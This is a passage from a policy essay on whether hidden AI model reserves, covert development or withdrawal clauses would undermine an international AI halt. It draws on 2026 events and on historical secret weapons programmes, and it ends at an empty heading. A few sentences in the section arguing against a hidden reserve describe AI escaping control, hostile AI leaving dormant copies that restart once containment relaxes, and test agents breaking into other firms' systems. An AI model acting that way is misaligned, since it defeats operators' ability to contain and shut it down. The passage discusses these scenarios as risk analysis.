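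The pauses of 2026 were also minor compared with a real halt. Mills and Sabin observe that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether. Both kept selling access to the models they had already released, so most customers would hardly have noticed. The pauses are good evidence that a developer will give up a few weeks of training after an embarrassing accident, but little evidence of whether it would give up a year or accept a permanent loss of its position.

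Deaths would probably give more influence to people who had little in 2026, including prosecutors, insurers and victims' families. Cruise shows how quickly a company can lose the power to decide when it resumes operating once officials stop trusting it. But Cruise's owner, General Motors, could abandon robotaxis and keep selling cars. OpenAI and Anthropic would have much stronger reasons to resist a long halt because they have no other large business.

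## Why an emergency creates demand for AI held in reserve

People who want AI development to stop after a disaster may also need AI to respond to it. Hospitals under cyberattack would want the best tool for finding flaws in their software, and doctors facing a new virus would want help designing a vaccine. A government that expects such needs has a reason to keep strong models, chips and researchers ready during a halt, and to hide them if the rules forbid them.

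### Defending computers

A small version of this conflict took place in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a newly released public version with extra safeguards. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied. The company said the government believed users could get around a safeguard meant to stop Fable from finding weaknesses in software.

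Two days later, more than 50 security leaders at American firms asked for the models back. They argued that the order would make it harder to find and fix flaws while hackers used other AI tools to exploit them, according to Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of work with Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The order restricted access to finished models but did not stop Anthropic from developing new ones. Defenders still objected almost immediately, even though no catastrophe had made their need more urgent.

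The signatories also argued that rival models, including China's Kimi 2.7, had similar abilities, which makes the loss look smaller. One of them, Joshua Saxe of Abundant Security, told Reuters that Mythos was "almost definitely the best" at finding bugs but only "an incremental advance" over models that were already open. If so, defenders could have managed for a while with the second-best model.

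Official advice relies even less on having the strongest AI. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the cyber security chiefs of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand wrote that attackers already use AI and that "Defenders must do the same". But most of the steps they recommended are old ones, such as installing security updates faster and replacing unsupported systems.

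In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter on cyber defence, without making any commitments. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that the signatories wanted AI companies to give defenders "their most capable response models during major cyber incidents". In the text OpenAI published, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, they ask only for "responsible model access", and recommend cheaper models for most of the work and frontier models for the hardest problems.

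If all models stopped improving, attackers and defenders would have roughly the same tools. Defenders would then want stronger ones mainly because they feared an attacker already had them, perhaps from a secret project.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists "countermeasure AI deployment", or using one AI against another that has escaped human control, among the responses to the mildest class of incident. For more serious incidents, the responses include shutting down networks and computing, and eventually the power supply. A reserve model would then be useless unless it had isolated chips and its own electricity.

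### Vaccines and drugs

*Will there be warning shots?* describes a scenario in which AI companies, after a pandemic, ask to build a better model to defend against the next one. The development of the COVID-19 vaccines suggests that such a model would save less time than it seems. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Trials, manufacturing and regulatory review took until December. A better model might pick a candidate less likely to fail, but it could not make volunteers develop immunity faster.

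Drug design leaves more room for improvement. Pfizer's antiviral pill Paxlovid did not reach patients until December 2021, about two years after the outbreak began, and chemists had spent part of that time finding and improving a suitable molecule.

Much of this work uses specialised programs that need far less computing than a frontier model. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in about 11 days on 128 processor cores. Even at full speed, those cores would have performed fewer than 10^22 operations. MIRI has proposed an international agreement under which developers would report training runs above 10^22 operations to inspectors, so they would not have to report a program like AlphaFold 2. Biologists could continue to develop such tools while frontier training stopped, although some might also help people design pathogens and need their own restrictions.

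### Military command

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had six months to phase Claude out. American forces attacked Iran that weekend with Claude still in their systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*.

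Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps the military choose targets. *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News, 2026), relaying the Washington Post, reports that the military struck 1,000 targets in the campaign's first 24 hours with the system's help. Jones, a lecturer on war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that carrying out the strikes in that way would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI.

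Pentagon leaders had already begun to worry about losing access to AI. After the American raid on Venezuela in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Anthropic's AI in the operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, took the question as a sign that the company might cut the military off. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), he recalls warning the defence secretary that soldiers could be at risk if the software failed or refused an instruction during a fight. He then sought the same terms from several AI companies, explaining, "I need redundancy".

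Replacing Claude took longer than planned. A memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's technology and allowed exemptions only for critical work where "no viable alternative exists" (CBS News, *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). A second memo in April moved the deadline to 29 September (Breaking Defense, 2026). By 10 September, Michael said the transition was about 90% complete.

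This dispute is good evidence that commanders would ask for exemptions from a halt, at least for the models they already had, even though it was about the terms of a contract and the phase-out period let the military keep using Claude. They might also ask for new models. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, partly because its developer might have fallen behind its competitors. A military that always wants the leading model has a reason to oppose a halt unless it is confident that its adversaries have stopped too.

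### What a reserve could consist of

A government or company could hold back stored weights, idle chips, trained staff, a model in classified use, or discoveries a model has already made. The costs and times in this table are rough estimates.

| Form of reserve | Cost | Time to restart | How easily hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | A few hundred dollars for a drive | Hours, if suitable chips are ready | Very easily |
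| 100,000 idle H100s | $1.4–1.8 billion a year in lost rent | Hours to days if installed; months or more if in storage | Hard in a data centre, easier in a warehouse |
| 500 leading researchers | $500 million a year, at $1 million each | Days to weeks | Hard, because people talk and colleagues notice absences |
| Classified use | Months of work to fit the model into secure systems | None, since the model is already running | Easily from the public, less so from inspectors with access |
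| Withheld discoveries | Almost nothing | Hours to weeks, depending on the software needed | Very easily, since a few people can remember them |

Stored weights are cheap because almost all the expense is in making them. The 5 × 10^26 operations of Grok 4's training run would take a single H100 about 350 million hours at the practical speed used earlier. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the run would consume roughly 490 gigawatt-hours. The run would cost about $550 million to $720 million at the rent mentioned earlier of $10 billion to $13 billion a year for a gigawatt of computing, not counting salaries and failed experiments.

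A model with a trillion weights would take up about two terabytes, which fits on a single drive. Training it would cost more than a million times as much as the drive. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 could hold the weights, and 32 would leave some room for the text the model was working on. Renting those 32 chips would cost about $50 to $70 an hour.

Using the model also takes little computing compared with training it. A model needs about two operations per weight for each fragment of text it reads or writes, which comes to 2 × 10^12 operations per fragment for this model. Processing ten billion fragments during an emergency would take 2 × 10^22 operations, one 25,000th of the number used in training. Many current models use only some of their weights for each fragment and would need fewer operations.

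A country could therefore keep a useful reserve with far fewer chips than it would need to train a new model. A researcher at MIRI guesses that chips equivalent to 10,000 to 500,000 H100s would escape monitoring under the agreement MIRI proposes. Even 10,000 H100s could run about 300 copies of the imagined model, each serving several users at once. That would be plenty for a military headquarters or a team defending the power grid, but not for every hospital and water company in a large country.

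Chips and staff would matter more if the owner wanted to resume development. Stored chips need a building with enough power and cooling, and researchers lose touch with a field they no longer practise. During a halt, the owner could use both for legitimate work, such as running existing models and fitting them into products. That would keep them available without the cost of leaving them idle, and would make it harder to tell whether the owner meant to restart.

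### What companies and governments already keep back

Companies already have strong models that the public can't use. In April 2026 Anthropic limited an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to about 40 organisations because of its hacking abilities, and named only 12 of them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that one of the unnamed users was the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department. The department was then arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that other agencies also wanted the model.

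When OpenAI announced the release of its Astra model in September, it also limited the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Earlier in the year, the government had asked OpenAI to offer its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners, DW reports.

A discovery can be as sensitive as the model that made it. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

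Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper described one attack that significantly weakened a proposed digital signature scheme and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk. The December weaknesses are in cryptography that people depend on now, and secrecy gives them time to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027.

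Until other organisations switch too, anyone who knows how to exploit the weaknesses has a potential weapon. The NSA both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, so other governments may suspect it of using the findings for both purposes, though no evidence of this has emerged.

Secrecy also made the public warnings confusing. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which the NSA called for an immediate change of encryption while officials also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. The companies and the government then coordinated their statements to calm people.

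### When keeping a secret would break a halt

This secrecy doesn't violate a halt, because no halt is in force. Companies often have good reasons to keep a model or discovery confidential, and some of those reasons would still be valid under a ban on development. Whether secrecy counted as cheating would depend on what the ban required.

Suppose an agreement forbids training stronger models and requires companies to report all existing ones to inspectors. A company that reports an unreleased model and keeps it from the public has complied. If it hides an extra copy of the weights, it has broken the reporting rule, even if nobody ever runs the copy. If it keeps training the model, it is engaged in covert continuation. The inspectors can keep what they learn confidential, so the company can report the model without disclosing it to the public.

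Withheld discoveries are harder to classify. A company could lawfully keep quiet about a cryptographic weakness that it found before the halt or with a model it was allowed to use. If it found the weakness with a forbidden model, keeping quiet would hide a breach. Inspectors might not be able to tell from the mathematics alone which model had produced the discovery, so they would need to know when and how the company made it. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld that kind of information in December.

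### The case against a hidden reserve

A stored model loses some of its value as the world changes. According to CyberScoop, the Five Eyes agencies expected in June 2026 that the hacking abilities companies were withholding would become widely available within the year. A government that stored a model at that time would soon have had no advantage over the public. Models would lose value more slowly during a halt that everyone observed, since nobody would be building better ones. But software would still change, and defenders would fix many of the flaws the model could exploit.

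The owner would also have trouble testing a hidden model, because a secret team could not hold a national exercise or invite independent experts to look for faults. A technician could load the weights within hours, but people would still have to connect the model to hospital networks or military software, learn where it makes mistakes and train its users. Defense One's sources estimated that replacing Claude could take the Pentagon three months or longer, according to CBS News. By Michael's figures, the work was still unfinished after six months, even though the Pentagon could work openly with several suppliers.

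The reserve might itself be dangerous. If an AI had caused the disaster by escaping control, an unreleased model from the same developer could share the fault, and people would be tempted in the emergency to give it wide access before checking for that fault. The agents that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 did so during tests, when staff were supposed to be watching them. Thieves could also copy the weights. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI hostile to its operators might leave dormant copies on other devices and restart when people relaxed containment measures. Officials who had promised that all dangerous models were offline would find it much harder to search for such copies if some of their colleagues were hiding models too.

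Inspectors who found one undeclared model would have little reason to believe it was the only one, and other countries might respond by resuming development, which could end the halt. The owner could insist that it kept the model only for defence, but a model that finds weaknesses in software is also useful to attackers.

Supporters of a hidden reserve could reply that spies and saboteurs would know where to find a declared model, and that a country that declared everything would be defenceless if its rival had hidden something. These are serious reasons to keep a reserve's location secret from the public, and perhaps to have more than one site. They are weaker reasons to hide the reserve from inspectors, because the rival can justify hiding its own models in the same way.

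### Keeping existing models in use

The simplest alternative is to let people keep using the models they already have. MIRI's proposed agreement would allow this as long as inspectors monitored the chips. Hospitals, security companies and armies could practise with their models every day, so they would not have to start up an unfamiliar one in a crisis. The June letter gives this approach some support, because its signatories thought widely available models were not far behind the best.

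An agreement that halted development but allowed existing models would have to define which models counted as existing. A laboratory might have finished a much stronger model a week before the halt and not released it. If the agreement allowed that model, developers would rush to complete training before the deadline. If it allowed only models already on the market, governments would worry that somebody had kept a better one. Placing finished but unreleased models under joint supervision might be a reasonable compromise.

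Existing models can also help attackers, and they can help researchers develop better models. If a model already on the market caused a disaster, the public might not accept keeping it in use. Officials could switch off that model and keep others running, but only if investigators could identify it.

### A jointly supervised emergency facility

Rival governments could keep the strongest model at a shared site and run it only when they agreed there was an emergency. Engineers could encrypt the weights and give each government part of the key, so that no government could start the model alone. They could also limit the speed of the site's connection to the outside world. At one megabit a second, copying two terabytes of weights would take about six months, but the connection could still carry roughly 125,000 characters of text a second, enough for many people to use the model.

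Countries have set up comparable reserves before. After smallpox was eradicated, governments agreed to confine the remaining known virus to one laboratory in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. The World Health Organization inspects the work there, and scientists use the virus to develop vaccines and drugs in case the disease returns. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a fuel bank in Kazakhstan of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which a member state can buy if its usual supply of reactor fuel fails. The bank gives countries one less reason to build their own enrichment plants, and a shared AI might similarly give them less reason to hide an AI of their own.

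A supervised stock does not prove that no others exist. The forgotten smallpox vials found near Washington in 2014 had escaped the official count for decades. Uranium is also easier to share than an AI, because the buyer uses it up. The governments supervising an AI would have to decide what it could do and who could see its answers.

Joint control would work better in a pandemic than in a war between the supervisors, since each could veto the other's request to use the model. A cyberattack might be over before they agreed. They could approve some uses in advance, such as searching hospital software for flaws, but the host country could still seize the building while the model was running. Splitting the decryption key between the supervisors would then offer little protection, because the chips need the decrypted weights to run the model.

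### A supervised "shadow" project

An international authority could also continue a small amount of development itself. MIRI discusses this as a response to the worry that, years into a halt, nobody would know what a secret project might have achieved. The authority would run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as it thought a secret project could have. The shadow project's progress would help inspectors estimate how advanced a secret project might be, and the work might also produce a newer model for emergencies.

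The MIRI researcher who describes the idea is undecided about it, sometimes comparing it to hiring people to break into a company's computers to test its security, and sometimes to proposing that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff". The researcher thinks the chance of losing control would be too high even under international supervision. If supervision could make this development safe, the world might not need the halt at all. But uncertainty about secret projects would grow if the agreement lasted for decades.

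Whether an authority should run a shadow project during a halt depends partly on how far the project goes. The authority could test new algorithms on small models and estimate what they would do at a larger scale, without training the large model. This would be safer, but the estimate might miss abilities that appear only in larger models, and staff could leak the algorithms to the projects the authority was trying to understand. To justify training a frontier model, the authority would need a strong case that the information was worth creating what the halt had forbidden.

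### Withdrawal clauses

An agreement can also let a country leave openly when it believes it has no other choice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A similar clause in an AI agreement would give a frightened government an alternative to cheating, and the notice period would give other countries time to negotiate or prepare.

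If countries had to give three months' notice before leaving an agreement to halt AI development, a country under cyberattack would have to wait too long, and the other members could still have too little time to protect themselves. A government that kept a million H100s installed and its researchers together could have a stronger model within weeks of leaving, and other members might withdraw as soon as they received its notice.

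A country might also try to avoid most of its notice period, as North Korea did when it left the nuclear treaty. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal one day before the three months were up. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it argued that it had only one day left to wait. An AI agreement could prevent this by requiring a full new notice period after any suspension. It could also keep inspectors in place and forbid training until the notice expired, while allowing the country to use existing models for its defence.

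## Weapons and surveillance programmes that continued in secret

Governments that gave up a weapon or technology have sometimes carried on with it in secret or kept some of it. The best documented cases involve biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. One case, an American surveillance programme, was mostly software.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), Britain's draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its biological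 weapons programme, which dated from 1928.

The new programme used genetic engineering to make bacteria that resisted antibiotics and viruses that evaded vaccines. It had 40 to 50 facilities and, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, 65,000 staff. Ken Alibek, a senior manager who defected in 1992, put the number at about 70,000 in Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. The programme also had at least seven reserve plants that could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

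Much of the research took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose institutes did some civilian work as cover. Managers told the more trusted employees that the secret work was defensive, and only a few that it was for weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia with 4,200 staff, about 30 people had the highest clearance, though many others must have guessed.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes the expansion partly to distrust. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but the KGB told Soviet scientists that it was continuing. Soviet biologists also wanted funding. The armed forces had considered closing the old programme in the late 1960s because it produced so little. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted the country to catch up in genetics and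 knew Soviet leaders would pay for weapons more readily than for medicines.

American intelligence may have made the distrust worse. After Nixon's decision, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States still had a secret programme, in an operation that ended in mid-1971. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas considered the operation a possible cause of the huge growth in Soviet anthrax production. Two years later, after describing his interviews with former officials, Leitenberg concluded that the false messages had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

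In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the laboratory was the source but could not prove it. The weapons programme stayed secret until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention more than 17 years earlier.

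Even then the Soviet biological weapons programme did not stop. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes documents showing that in January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry proposed telling the West slightly more about Sverdlovsk. The defence minister objected because this would contradict earlier denials, and the foreign ministry gave in. The American and British ambassadors protested on 14 May, but in August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, still told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." Western experts first visited the sites in January 1991. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence the following year, but in 2014 Leitenberg reported that three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

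### Iraq after the strike on Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for nuclear weapons. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbade it to build such weapons. After the strike, Iraq secretly began developing ways to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb.

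*Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* reports that Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after the attack on the Osiraq reactor. Saddam Hussein brought the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar back from prison to work on the programme and eventually run it. Jafar persuaded him to remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, saying, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." International inspectors could then confirm that the reactor was in ruins while the new work went on elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their factories and hide the heat they gave off.

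Inspections under the treaty made this easier because they then concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, as Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The programme stayed hidden for about ten years, until Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to admit United Nations inspectors with much wider powers. The inspectors were surprised by how large the programme was and how close it had come to producing a bomb, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*.

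Scholars still dispute whether Israel's strike caused Iraq's secret programme. Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that it triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Reiter agrees that the strike made Saddam more determined, but thinks he had already ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon, in which case Iraq continued an existing project in secret.

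Reiter also doubts that the reactor would have been much use for weapons. The CIA estimated that the reactor could make about 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, and Israel estimated 8. Even a very sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. French technicians worked at the site, and France could have cut off the fuel if they had noticed Iraq diverting plutonium.

Jeremy Tamsett, whose case for the strike Reiter considers the best argued, points out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. He argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult. Reiter replies that Iraqi scientists had not solved the problems of designing a bomb either, so they probably would not have had one by 1991 even with the reactor. Jafar expected the enrichment machines to be ready by 1993 or 1994.

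The strike may well have delayed Iraq in the 1980s but left it with a more dangerous nuclear programme in the 1990s. Much of the detail comes from former Iraqi scientists, who contradict one another. Saddam's son-in-law called one of them, Khidhir Hamza, a "professional liar". Even so, the case is a warning against sabotaging a rival's AI project, because the attacker may destroy the part it can see and lose track of the rest. International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that such attacks can create "a false sense of security".

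### Total Information Awareness

After the September 2001 attacks, the Pentagon began Total Information Awareness, a research programme that aimed to predict terrorist attacks by searching government databases and people's personal records. Its component projects had a research budget of $137.5 million in 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*. The programme alarmed privacy campaigners, and in September 2003 Congress ended its funding and closed the office that ran it.

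But the law, as printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), exempted counterterrorism tools described in a classified annex. Intelligence agencies could use these tools overseas or against people who were not US citizens.

National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) revealed that two of the most important projects had moved to a research office at NSA headquarters. One was a prototype that tied the programme's tools together, built under a $19 million contract. An executive at the contractor told colleagues that a new sponsor would let them continue much of the work under the name "Basketball". Another employee reminded staff to refer to Total Information Awareness as terminated. The second project, Genoa II, became "Topsail" and received a further $3.7 million contract in October 2005. The new contract documents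 described the projects in almost the same words as the old documents.

The secret came out within about five months, when an Associated Press report, quoted by the Slashdot user unassimilatible in *Total Information Awareness, Disguised And Alive*, disclosed that some projects had gone to intelligence offices. National Journal identified the projects two years later from documents and unnamed sources. By then, Topsail was losing its funding.

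This is the weakest example of cheating among the three cases, because Congress had knowingly paid for some of the work to continue. But the public had debated whether the government should build such tools at all, and most people would have concluded from the vote that it had stopped. In February 2006 Senator Ron Wyden, who had helped lead the campaign against the programme, was still asking intelligence chiefs whether its projects were "going on somewhere else", and the NSA's former director offered to answer in a closed session.

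### Toxins in a CIA storeroom

President Nixon ordered the destruction of American biological weapons in November 1969 and extended the order to toxins, poisons made by living things, in February 1970. The CIA had a small stock of both at Fort Detrick, the Army's biological laboratory in Maryland. The Army destroyed most of this stock in 1970, but about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, in theory enough to kill thousands of people, and 8 milligrams of cobra venom ended up in a CIA storeroom.

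Colby (1975) told the Senate in *Statement by W. E. Colby Director of Central Intelligence* that a middle-ranking officer had decided to keep the toxin after talking to a colleague. Destroying it seemed senseless to the officer because it was so difficult and expensive to isolate and there would be no new supply. Neither man told his superiors. The CIA's leaders remembered giving clear orders to destroy everything, but the exhibits in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976) include a draft "Contingency Plan for Stockpile of Biological Warfare Agents" that a CIA chemist dictated two days after the toxin order.

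Only two or three CIA officers at a time had access to the Fort Detrick project, and they wrote little down. The Defense Department's inventory did not list the toxin either, and the Church Committee questioned a department official about the discrepancy. Colby had repeatedly told staff to report questionable activities, and the project came to light in May 1975 when a CIA officer who was not part of it mentioned it. Investigators then searched the storerooms.

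Two people had therefore disobeyed a president's order for five years while the country otherwise carried it out. Nobody used the toxin, and it made no military difference. Like the officer, an engineer might think it wasteful to delete an AI model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and keep it.

### An open reserve for nuclear tests

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. In September 1961 the Soviet Union had suddenly ended an informal pause in testing with a long series of explosions it had prepared in secret. The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. With this in mind, the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty only on certain conditions, including that the country stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly.

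President Kennedy accepted the conditions, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The government kept a test base on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific and equipped three aircraft as flying laboratories. Scientists used the aircraft to study solar eclipses, which also gave the crews practice. Congress stopped paying for the atoll's role in 1993, and the United States never resumed atmospheric testing.

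The reserve broke no rule, and the Soviet Union knew about it. It probably helped the treaty to pass, because senators did not have to trust Moscow completely. Hundreds of underground tests also gave the weapons laboratories' staff work to do. The treaty ended one way of testing weapons but did not stop their development, much as a ban on the largest AI training runs might let developers keep improving their models by other means.

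### Syria's undeclared chemical weapons

In August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The United States blamed the Syrian government and threatened air strikes. To avoid them, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) soon found gaps in Syria's declaration and traces of chemicals it did not list. Syria amended the declaration repeatedly but never explained all the discrepancies. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. International investigators held the Syrian government responsible and concluded that the sarin had probably been made with an ingredient from Syria's original stockpile.

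Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities promised to cooperate. In 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been involved in chemical weapons work, far more than Assad had declared. Inspectors began visiting them that year but could not yet say how much material remained. Israel had bombed suspected weapons sites soon after Assad fled, and the strikes may have destroyed evidence.

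The agreement still removed most of a large arsenal, but the small part that Syria hid or rebuilt was enough to kill people. If Syria had kept all 1,300 tonnes, its army could have carried out many more attacks like the one on Ghouta.

### Two programmes that ended

The American offensive biological weapons programme seems to have ended as Nixon ordered, apart from toxins that the CIA kept. The Army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 in front of American and foreign journalists, and much of Fort Detrick became a cancer research centre. Leitenberg found that Soviet intelligence never located a continuing American programme. Nixon's officials had little reason to cheat, since the country had nuclear weapons and they doubted that biological weapons were militarily useful.

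Opening the former weapons laboratories to visitors did not convince the Soviet Union that the weapons work had stopped. According to Zilinskas, the Soviet health minister toured them in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. A government that has stopped may be unable to prove it to a rival that expects deception.

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and had started a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme, soon after taking office in 1989. Technicians dismantled the bombs, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993. International inspectors then examined the production records and found that the quantities of enriched uranium were consistent with South Africa's declaration. They worked without many of the design papers, which officials had destroyed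 to stop the knowledge from spreading.

By then the bombs had lost much of their purpose. Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the white minority government wanted to end its isolation before it gave up power. Some critics think it also did not want a black majority government to inherit the bombs. South Africa's record of honesty is mixed, however. In the 1980s it ran Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological weapons programme, although it had joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975.

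### Which cases followed a disaster

Only Syria's disarmament closely followed a mass-casualty event. The test ban followed a near-disaster, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which Baker says persuaded world leaders to do more to prevent nuclear war.

| Case | What led to the halt | Time until exposure | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | A treaty | 17 years | A defector |
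| Iraq's nuclear programme | An attack | 10 years | Inspections after a lost war |
| Total Information Awareness | Protests and a vote in Congress | 5 months; project names after 2 years | Officials, documents and journalists |
| CIA toxins | A president's order | 5 years | A tip from an officer, then a search |
| American test readiness | A treaty after a near-disaster | Never secret | The government announced it |
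| Syria's chemical weapons | A sarin attack and a threat of air strikes | Doubts within a year; strong evidence after 3½ years | Inspectors and another sarin attack |
| American biological weapons | A president's decision | No wider breach known | Not applicable |
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | A change in politics and security | No breach known | Not applicable |

Even in Syria, the government seems to have disarmed because it feared American bombs. It had no reason to fear its own sarin and had probably caused the disaster itself. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how governments would behave if they stopped developing AI out of fear of the technology.

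Accidents inside the Soviet programme are more relevant, because they harmed the weapons' developers and people living nearby. In 1937 the deputy director of a military institute near Moscow caught plague during an experiment and then travelled into the city. He and two people he infected died. Zilinskas recounts that the Kremlin responded by moving the institute to an island in a lake. After the Sverdlovsk accident of 1979, the government closed the anthrax plant and moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Both accidents led officials to move the work farther from large cities, where it continued.

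A secret AI project that had an accident might also move its work elsewhere, particularly if only a few officials knew what had happened. This would be harder to do if the whole world had seen the accident.

### Programmes that nobody found

A list of known cases cannot show how often governments cheat, because the most successful secret programmes are missing from it. If a secret programme had a 5% chance of exposure each year, its chance of being exposed within ten years would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. There would then be about three unknown programmes of that age for every two known ones. The true exposure rate is unknown and must differ greatly between countries.

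The known cases also come disproportionately from governments that fell or lost control of their secrets. Historians can study the Soviet programme because the Soviet Union collapsed, and inspectors could search Iraq because it had lost a war. In Syria and South Africa, new governments opened files or sites that the old ones had kept closed. The American secrets came out through Congress and the press. A stable, secretive state that wins its wars would leave much less evidence.

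Baker finds that the strongest systems for checking nuclear agreements have had no known major failures, though this record can only include failures that people have discovered. These systems replaced weaker ones that had missed serious breaches, including Iraq's, and would have been much harder to create if nobody had discovered those breaches.

Compliance is also easy to overlook, because journalists rarely write about countries that keep their word. By July 2023 eight countries had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Few people know that Albania, India and South Korea were among them. More than 180 countries have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and only a handful are known to have broken that promise while belonging to the treaty. Most of the others never wanted such weapons, so their compliance is weak evidence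 of how a country that badly wants to stay ahead in AI would behave.

Inspectors can also confirm that a country has destroyed everything it declared without knowing what it left out. Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed its declared chemical weapons. Six months later, attackers used a Soviet-designed nerve agent to poison a former spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies responsibility.

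### What went with cheating

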